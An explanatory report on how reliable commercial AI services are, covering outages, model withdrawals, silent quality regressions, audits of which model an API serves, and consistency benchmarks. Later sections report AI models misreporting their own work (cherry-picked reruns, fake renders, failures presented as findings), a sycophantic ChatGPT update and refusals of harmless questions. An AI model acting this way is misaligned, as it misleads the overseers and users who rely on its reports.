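Ookla, which runs the outage-tracking site Downdetector, analyzed 3.72 million reports made by American users between January 2025 and mid-April 2026 about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and two cloud services. It counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than 10 times its median number of daily reports. Together, the four AI apps had six disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026).

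Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 disruption days in early 2026, but the method inflates its count. Downdetector had almost no reports about Claude in early 2025, when it had fewer users, and this lowered its median. Suppose an app has a median of 20 reports a day, so that a disruption day requires more than 200. If its users then increase tenfold, ordinary complaints alone could reach 200, and a small fault would be enough to pass the threshold. The other three apps had 12 disruption days between them. ChatGPT had only two, even though it had four of the five largest spikes in the data, including about 68,000 reports on 2 December 2025.

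The number of reports also does not measure how long an outage lasts. On 3 September 2026 Claude's main incident lasted nearly three hours and peaked at about 1,400 reports, according to Notebookcheck. ChatGPT's lasted about two hours and peaked at more than 35,000. People may also report an outage when the fault is in their own internet connection, and a deployer whose software fails at night may not report anything.

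User reports are still a useful check on the providers, because they can show a fault before the official page does, as they did that day. Ookla was probably right that Claude was the least dependable of the four in early 2026, since Anthropic's own uptime figures for that spring were poor. But Ookla's count can't show how much worse the service had become.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On that day, the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed within a few hours. Anthropic recorded a 19-minute problem with Claude Sonnet 5 from 12:37 UTC and a larger one, across several models, from 13:26 to 16:16. xAI reported failures from 13:30, and OpenAI had errors in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex from 14:58 to 16:55. Some users also reported trouble with Gemini, but Google did not confirm an outage.

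The timing of the outages suggests a shared cause, and many news reports blamed Microsoft's Azure data centers in the eastern United States. Notebookcheck found no entry for that region in Azure's incident history. An Anthropic spokesperson called the problem an "infrastructure issue" without naming a supplier, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, and none of the companies identified a common cause. The overlap may have been a coincidence, or the companies may share a dependency that does not appear on public status pages.

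Chu and colleagues recommended keeping a second provider as a backup because they saw no correlation between the outages of different companies, but their own figures give some reason for doubt. ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of the 29 days when Claude had one, or 24%, compared with 11% of all the days in ChatGPT's record. The numbers are small, outages on the same day need not have overlapped, and both services fail more often on weekdays. A second provider still helps, as it did on 3 September, when Gemini apparently stayed up. But deployers who multiply the two failure rates together risk underestimating how often both services will be down at once.

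In November 2026, a Microsoft 365 fault caused more than 24 hours of disruption to the mail, calendar and search tools that connect Claude to the service, according to Anthropic's (2026) incident log. Because of this shared dependency, an assistant built to search a company's email could be useless during the outage even if Claude itself was working perfectly.

### Models withdrawn by decision

A customer can also lose access to a model because the provider retires it. Software that requests the retired model by name then gets an error. The customer has to switch to another model and retest its product, since instructions written for the old model may not work as well with the new one.

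Paying for capacity in advance ties a customer to a particular model but secures it only for a limited time. OpenAI's Scale Tier covers one fixed version, called a snapshot, for at least 30 days. Anthropic's Priority Tier commitments also specified a version and ran for at most 12 months. A model can stay available much longer than these terms. In July 2026 OpenAI still listed GPT-4o, released in May 2024, for Scale Tier.

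A government order may force a provider to withdraw a model before deployers have time to plan. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Deployers that relied on either model lost it for about 19 days and had to switch to an older Claude model or another company's model.

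Anthropic's published uptime barely reflects the withdrawal of the two models, if at all. For the 90 days to 26 August, which include the whole withdrawal, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.46% uptime for its API, equivalent to less than 12 hours of downtime. If Anthropic had counted the withdrawal as a partial outage, weighted at 30% as OpenAI did, the figure would have been below 94%. The API was running and other Claude models were answering requests, so the published figure is accurate for the service as a whole. For a product that depended on one of the withdrawn models, availability over the same 90 days was at most 79%.

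## Unannounced changes in the quality of a model

A drop in the quality of a model's answers is harder for a deployer to notice than the model's withdrawal, because the software still receives answers and the provider's uptime figure does not change. The drop may not breach the contract either, since consumer terms let providers change a service without notice. Most of what outsiders know about these drops comes from engineering reports that providers chose to publish.

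### Three faults in Claude in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic began investigating late that month and found three overlapping faults, which it describes in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

One fault sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for a version of the model with a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. From 5 August, the fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share rose after engineers made a routine change on 29 August to the way the system spreads requests across servers, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

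These percentages understate how many people got a bad answer. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up messages usually went to the same server as the first, so one user could get poor answers for a whole session while a colleague saw nothing wrong. Customers who bought Claude through a cloud company were mostly unaffected. The share of misrouted messages peaked at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

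Another fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic installed a faulty configuration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai greeting, or a program an obvious syntax error. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault involved the compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for the chips. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the most likely. The model is too large for one chip, so several chips must combine their results to find the most likely tokens. Claude calculated the probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. Steps at different precision could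 then rank different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes left out of the selection. Claude might, for example, be unable to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris".

Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believes it may have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on seemingly irrelevant conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic eventually replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which was slightly less efficient.

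### Why Anthropic's tests missed them

Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and released changes to a small group first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and could still reach a correct answer.

Benchmarks are also too noisy to show a fault that affects few requests. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, Claude normally gets 80% of them right, and eight of the questions (0.8%) go to the wrong server. Even if Claude got all eight wrong, its score would fall by at most 0.8 percentage points. Chance differences in which questions are on the test typically move the score by about 1.3 points.

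The complaints were a better signal, but engineers had trouble interpreting them. Privacy controls limited their access to conversations that users had not reported, and each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's routing change. Anthropic said it would start running quality tests continuously on its production systems, where they might catch a routing error.

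### Claude Code in spring 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced another wave of complaints to three changes to the software around the model. The API was unaffected. Claude Code adds its own instructions, settings and stored history to what the user types, and a change to any of these can make the same model produce worse results.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. This setting controls how long the model thinks before it acts. High effort sometimes took so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster for most tasks and gave "slightly lower intelligence". The company told users about the change in a dialog box and let them switch back, but most kept the new default. It restored high effort as the default on 7 April after users complained.

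The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so that Claude can see why it made each edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, because the cached copy of the conversation would be gone by then and a shorter history would be quicker and cheaper to process again. Because of the bug, Claude Code cleared the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of its reasons, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

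The bug also stopped the cache from working properly, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's staff had not caught the bug. Two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. They fixed the bug on 10 April.

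On 16 April, with the launch of Opus 4.7, Anthropic added an instruction limiting Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final response unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. When engineers later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

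A deployer would struggle to detect a drop in a model's success rate from 80% to 77%. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the deployer would need results from about 2,900 tasks before the change and another 2,900 after it. Repeating the same tasks after the change reduces the number needed, but few small companies keep a test set close to that size.

### What users could check

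In its 2025 report, Anthropic wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". In its 2026 report, it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models". Nothing in either report contradicts these statements as worded. But Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort deliberately, knowing that this would slightly reduce quality. The company can say that it changed a setting and not the model, but that distinction matters little to someone whose coding agent has become worse.

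Users could check whether Claude Code's behavior had changed. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching the code first to editing it first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* notes that Anthropic's report does not verify all her claims, but the symptoms closely match the causes Anthropic identified.

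Users could not check why the quality had changed. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to save money and used speed as an excuse. Session files cannot show whether this is true, because the code would do the same thing whatever the motive. Anthropic told Fortune that computing power was a constraint across the industry, so it has a reason to economize, but that is not evidence that it lied.

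### Comparable cases at OpenAI and Google

A regression can also come from training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

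OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good before the launch, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The A/B test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because people often like being flattered. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and launched the update because of the users' reactions. It began to withdraw the update on 28 April, and the full rollback took about a day.

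OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to let problems with a model's behavior block a launch.

A later regression was much less harmful but lasted longer. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced the increase to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", but the increase also spread to responses without it. Users and employees noticed the change, but it did not show up in evaluation scores. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company had to suppress the word in its coding tool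 Codex by adding an instruction.

Users may complain that a model has become worse even when the provider finds no large fault. After users reported that Codex had become worse in autumn 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), a report by OpenAI's Codex team, found no single problem that would explain a steady decline. The team removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse. A bug that could make the model switch languages mid-answer affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

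Some of the trouble came from how people were using Codex. More sessions were relying on a feature that replaces a conversation with a summary when it becomes too long, and the team's tests confirmed that quality fell with each summary. OpenAI moved all its staff to the same setup as its customers to look for faults that staff might be missing. Six months later, Anthropic announced a similar but less complete step after finding that its staff often used a different build of Claude Code from the public one.

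In Google's best-documented case, developers who requested the 25 March preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro by name began receiving the 6 May version in May 2025. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer wrote that requests that had taken 20 seconds now took more than five minutes. Another posted the metadata from a reply, which named the newer version. Software that checked this field could therefore detect the switch, but the developers complained that Google had given them no notice.

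Others in the thread replied, correctly, that Google's documentation allowed preview models to change without notice. But a date in a model's name strongly suggests a fixed version, and the thread's author had asked only that Google honor the date or clarify its policy. According to the thread's title, Google responded formally eight days later. According to a reply in *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, Google later redirected the May version as well, to the general version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

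### Testing which model an API serves

Deployers can log the model name that comes with each reply, but the company serving the model supplies that name. A dishonest company could charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. It could also serve a quantized version, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits. Quantization saves memory and computing power but can slightly change the answers.

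The simplest check is to run a benchmark and compare the score with the published one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) found that this detects large differences but not quantization. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2%, its quantized version 77.8% and the much smaller 8-billion-parameter version 62.8%. A company could also recognize questions from a well-known benchmark and send only those to the genuine model.

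Asking the model what it is works even less well. When Cai and colleagues gave other models a hidden instruction to call themselves Llama, the models mostly did so. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of quantized models from that of the originals were right about half the time, no better than chance. Comparing replies word for word also fails, because identical prompts can produce different answers even with randomness turned off. Across 100 prompts, the output of the researchers' own copies of two models never exactly matched that of the commercial services.

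Benchmarks can also track one service over time. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou did this with ChatGPT in *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, which Cai and colleagues cite as evidence of drift. One objection to the study is that it confused behavior with ability. If an update makes a model put formatting marks around its code, a test that runs the whole reply as a program will fail, even if the code is as good as before. The change may still break a deployer's software, so it counts as a loss of consistency, but it doesn't show that the model has become worse at programming.

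### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares many replies from the API with many from a genuine copy of the model. One version, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin proposed in 2024, scores the similarity of two replies by counting the positions where they have the same token. It then calculates:

difference = average similarity within the API's replies + average similarity within the genuine replies − 2 × average similarity between the two groups

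If both groups of replies come from the same model, the measured difference between them should be close to zero. To see how large a difference chance can produce, the tester repeatedly shuffles the replies between the groups and recalculates the difference. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that this method flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models. A flag means only that the output differs, which could be due to innocent differences in software or settings.

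Cai and colleagues found that the test is easy to evade. With smaller models, it caught quantization less than 20% of the time even when every reply came from the quantized version. With a larger model, it did no better than chance when 20% of the replies were from the quantized version.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind designed to be harder to spot and cheaper to run. It sends each prompt once to the API and 100 times to a genuine copy of the model. It scores every reply by how predictable its words are to the genuine model and records where the API's reply ranks among the 100. If the models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. Too many ranks near one end suggest a different model.

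The table shows how often this rank test and the similarity test detected quantized models, averaged over shares of substituted replies from 0% to 100%. A test that couldn't detect substitution would score about 0.05, its rate of false alarms.

| Model | 4-bit version, rank test | 4-bit version, similarity test | 8-bit version, rank test | 8-bit version, similarity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
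| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Both tests could therefore barely detect 8-bit versions, which are closer to the original than 4-bit ones. The rank test was much better at detecting hidden instructions meant to remove a model's safeguards, scoring at least 0.86 in all six cases.

Zhu and colleagues also tested commercial hosting services and found that Llama's replies on two of them, Nebius and Novita, differed significantly from those of the genuine model. The similarity test also flagged Mistral on Hugging Face's service every time, but this was because each reply was missing a space at the start. When the researchers restored the space, the difference was no longer significant.

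*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, addresses false alarms more generally. Honest companies choose different settings for randomness and repetition and often add their own instructions, usually without documenting these choices. When the researchers adjusted the rank and similarity tests to tolerate such differences, neither test detected a company that substituted a cheaper model when answering 10% of 200 requests.

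An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the replies together, while occasional substitution leaves a few replies that look very unlike the claimed model's. The researchers' own method corrects for the general shift and then counts the outliers. With 10% substitution and 200 requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 settings tested, for less than $0.16 in API charges. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% for each of 26 services that the researchers had classed as honest.

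*API-TAIL* was least effective when the substitute was the previous release of the same model. In one such setting, it detected no cases at 10% substitution and only 7% of cases at 25%. This weakness matters because an older release is an obvious substitute.

### Token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. The probabilities contain much more information than the text alone, because a small change to a model can alter them without changing the words it outputs.

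Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to an API, asked for one token back and recorded the logarithms of the probabilities. They repeated this to get an average for each token, because the figures fluctuate even when the model stays the same. Later they took a new set of averages and calculated:

change = average, over all tokens, of |old average − new average|

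In laboratory tests with small open models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the similarity test. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found likely changes at several hosting companies, including nine across 14 services at Fireworks and 11 across 71 at Chutes. The method cannot distinguish changes to a model from changes to the company's software or chips, so these counts do not measure how often quality fell.

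Testing that relies on output probabilities also depends on the company's cooperation, since an API can stop returning them. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned probabilities. OpenAI offered them for some models, but Anthropic offered none when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

### Models that nobody else can run

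The similarity test, the rank test and *API-TAIL* all need a genuine copy of the model, so they work only for models whose parameters are public. A customer who buys Claude from Anthropic has no independent copy to compare it with.

A customer who buys a closed model from a reseller can use the provider's own API as the reference. *KBF* (2026) does this, identifying models by the limits of their knowledge. Across 16 services, it detected all 155 of the substitutions that would have saved a reseller money, and it raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a service with itself. *AgentProv* identifies models by which tools they choose in a given situation, and it distinguished the two models in all 630 pairs it tested. These results are much stronger than the earlier ones, but they mostly concern substitutions by resellers rather than changes by the provider. If the provider changes its own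 API, the reference changes too, unless the customer has kept earlier results.

A customer may also get the right model but less reasoning than they were billed for. Researchers have only recently begun to test for this, for instance in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026).

### Proof from the provider

Stronger evidence requires the provider to take part. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a trusted auditor train a small add-on for each model. The add-on makes a secret set of words slightly more likely to appear in the summary of the model's reasoning that users see, and the auditor can later check a summary for those words. The check shows which model the summary is consistent with, but a provider could still use one model for the summary and another for the answer.

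Attested hardware comes closest to proving which model a provider is running. Some recent chips can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed record of the software and parameters loaded there, which a customer can compare with a published fingerprint of the genuine model. The customer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, the number of tokens produced per second fell by less than 3%, but the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The main obstacle is that providers have to adopt the system and publish the fingerprints.

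Even attested hardware can prove only what is running, not whether it is running well. In August 2025, it could have confirmed that a customer was getting the genuine Claude Haiku 3.5 while the compiler fault was dropping the most likely next word.

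## Independent tests of accuracy and consistency

Benchmark scores are usually the share of questions a model got right on a single try. A deployer also needs to know whether a request that worked once will work again, which this average doesn't show.

### Three ways to count success

Suppose a deployer has three models read the totals on ten invoices, and each model reads every invoice four times. Each model could be right 90% of the time and still behave very differently from the other two.

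| Where the model goes wrong | Average accuracy | Right at least once in four tries | Right on all four tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance of error on every invoice | 90% | 99.99% | 66% |
| Wrong half the time on two invoices, never on the others | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| Always wrong on one invoice, never on the others | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The best of several tries is a useful measure when answers are easy to check. A programmer can generate four versions of a program, run them all through a test and keep one that passes. The deployer with the invoices can't do this without already knowing the totals, so success on every try is a better measure for it. A model that always fails on the same invoice is also easier to manage than one that fails intermittently, because testing will reveal the problem and a person can handle that type of invoice.

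*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov and Petrov, 2026) tested coding agents on 21 tasks in Ruby on Rails, a web application framework. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs (92%) and solved 20 of the 21 tasks (95%) at least once. If each task was run three times, which would account for the 63 runs, the model solved only 18 or 19 tasks (86% or 90%) every time.

### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), by researchers at Google, tests how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It has 544 questions in 136 groups of four. The questions in each group test the same skill, with small changes such as different names or a different layout. The researchers put every question to 18 models six times, without tools such as web search.

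Their strictest score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which makes 16 right answers in a row. They estimate it from the six runs. If a model got a question right *c* times out of six, then:

chance of four right answers = ways to choose 4 of the *c* right answers ÷ ways to choose 4 of all 6 answers

A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six scores 5 ÷ 15, or 33%, on that question. The group's score is the product of its four question scores, so one mistake in 24 answers cuts it from 100% to 33%.

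The best five models got 96% to 98% of questions right on one try but averaged 86% on the strict score. The table shows some of the 18 models, each at the highest reasoning effort tested.

| Model | Right on one try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
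| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If the top five models' mistakes had fallen at random, their strict scores would have averaged about 60%. They scored higher because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so it got nearly all of its missed questions wrong every time. Asking again would not have corrected those answers, and getting the same answer twice would have given a user false confidence. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

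Refusals caused part of Claude's shortfall. Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 1.6% of runs, which lowered its strict score by 4.4 points. Refusing a harmless question, such as one about coffee mugs, is annoying, but the user can see that it happened.

These scores probably exaggerate how often models fail on everyday requests, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. The exam also doesn't show that people are more consistent than models. Individual human raters, working without calculators, tried one question from each group and got 90.8% right, a lower score than the best models got. A person who made random errors at that rate would get four questions in a row right only 68% of the time.

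The human raters did best on pictures, whereas misread pictures accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. On groups of questions without pictures, the top nine models had strict scores between 83% and 97%. A deployer that processes contracts as text can therefore expect fewer of these errors than one that processes photographs of damaged cars.

Reasoning effort also affects some models' consistency. At low effort, GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. Claude Sonnet 5.5's single-try score fell 12 points and its strict score fell 32, while Gemini 4 Neon's scores did not fall. A cut in default effort like the one Anthropic made to Claude Code in March 2026 could therefore reduce consistency much more than it reduces average scores.

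### Stable scores and varying answers

Some tests find very little variation between runs. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) gave several models the same exam-style questions about Scrum, a project management method, five times. Each model's total score varied by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. A buyer who only wants to rank models can probably rely on one run. But individual answers can change even when the total doesn't, since a model that fixes one mistake and makes another gets the same score.

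Consistency also depends on the kind of question. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers asked a DeepSeek model the same 44 questions about one academic paper eight times. On a scale where 1 means the answers match, similarity averaged 0.92 for simple facts, such as the publication reference, and 0.55 for explanations. Two different explanations can both be right, so a low score does not necessarily mean an error. Varying explanations would still be a problem for a bank that has to give customers a stable reason for refusing a loan.

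### Agents

An agent has more chances to go wrong than a chatbot because it takes many steps. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models as agents, five times per task, on 165 general tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They calculated consistency as:

consistency = average, over all tasks, of (2 × share of successful runs − 1)²

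An agent that succeeds in all five runs of a task scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails in all five. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The score measures consistency separately from ability, so a buyer needs to look at both.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the general tasks. The agents coped well when the researchers made a tool fail, but rewording an instruction could still change the result. Newer models were better at estimating their own chance of success and broke task rules much less often. Wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation.

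Several later releases have overtaken the newest models in that study, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. On Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's strict score rose from 49.7% with Claude Fable 5.1, released at the start of September 2026, to 73.7% with Fable 5.2 about ten weeks later. Answering a simple question is much easier than handling an airline booking, but such a large gain in consistency makes a general plateau seem unlikely.

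A widely quoted measure of AI agents' progress requires them to succeed only half the time. The evaluation group METR estimates the longest task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete at that rate. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) put this at about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That shows impressive ability, but a deployer can't promise customers a service that fails half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

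A success rate also leaves out how bad the failures are. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) points out that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. An agent that forgets to attach a file and one that deletes a customer database could have the same score.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether an agent can finish a whole job to a professional standard. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it from 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Human judges compare the agent's work on each project with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

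When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, cautions that the latest score does not mean AI could do 41.3% of the world's jobs, since the index covers a limited selection of remote projects.

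Better software around the models contributed to the rise. In the mid-2026 round, a second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending the work back until it approved the work or the budget ran out, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project and the other models $50. Someone who types the same brief into a chat window shouldn't expect the same success rate.

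Even at 41.3%, a buyer would have to reject nearly six projects in ten, and doesn't know in advance which ones. The projects were worth about $600 each on average. Suppose a run costs $150, an expert's inspection costs $100, and the buyer pays a freelancer $600 to redo each rejected project:

expected cost = $150 + $100 + 0.587 × $600 ≈ $602

At these prices the agent saves no money. With a success rate of 80%, the expected cost would fall to $370. A buyer can also lower the cost by repairing rejected work instead of starting again, or by using the agent only for the kinds of project it handles well.

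In one 3D modeling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renders, which a judge could detect only by opening the model file and examining its geometry. When the Center for AI Safety tried using AI judges instead of human ones, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold and Opus 4.8's about two and a half times.

### When models report on their own work

An experiment described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) gives buyers good reason not to cut back on checking by relying on an agent's own account of what it did. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Adjusted for its slowness, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method did not improve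 performance.

Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models repeated nearly identical training runs, whose scores vary by chance, and presented the best results as if they were ordinary performance. Even if a method is useless, the best score from ten runs will typically be about one and a half standard deviations above the average. Fable 5 described its reruns in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up.

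Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate, and they found the write-ups misleading rather than directly untrue. Either way, a buyer needs someone to check the underlying results.

Epoch also tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as planning research and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees. The work on every task would have needed revision or rejection. For example, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of the runs in an experiment could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that neither model met Epoch's standard.

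### Invented facts and citations

Models sometimes make false claims that no source supports, such as describing a court case that never happened. Rabanser and colleagues cite an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability, including invented facts, was the most common concern about AI.

A model's measured error rate depends heavily on how often it declines to answer. In September 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined the other 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many false answers. These models are old and SimpleQA was designed to be difficult, so neither error rate applies to ordinary use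 of a current model.

A model can also signal doubt while answering. Kelly and colleagues found that Anthropic's models hedged or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Most wrong answers therefore came with no sign of doubt. The researchers did not label correct answers for hedging, so it is unclear whether the models hedge more often when they are wrong.

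The professional who relies on an invented citation usually bears the consequences. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief citing six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000; OpenAI was not a party to the case.

Deloitte's Australian firm had a similar problem with a report on the welfare system, for which the government had agreed to pay about A$440,000. An academic noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version disclosing its use of an OpenAI model through Microsoft's Azure, and in October 2025 agreed to repay the final installment of its fee.

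In both cases, a person could have found the error by looking up the reference. Citations are among the easiest parts of a document to check, and an invented figure without a source is harder to catch, so these cases may be better evidence of how people use models than of which errors are most common.

### From test results to everyday use

Humanity's First Exam tested models without tools, so a product that lets a model run code might avoid some of their counting errors. A product that must handle long instructions and blurry photographs from customers might make more of them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that benchmarks for research agents mostly cover narrow tasks with easily verified results, and so leave out much of what researchers do.

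Rare errors are especially hard to rule out. A model that makes one mistake in every 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of answering 1,000 test questions without a mistake. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 correct answers and no wrong ones, on requests like those the product will receive.

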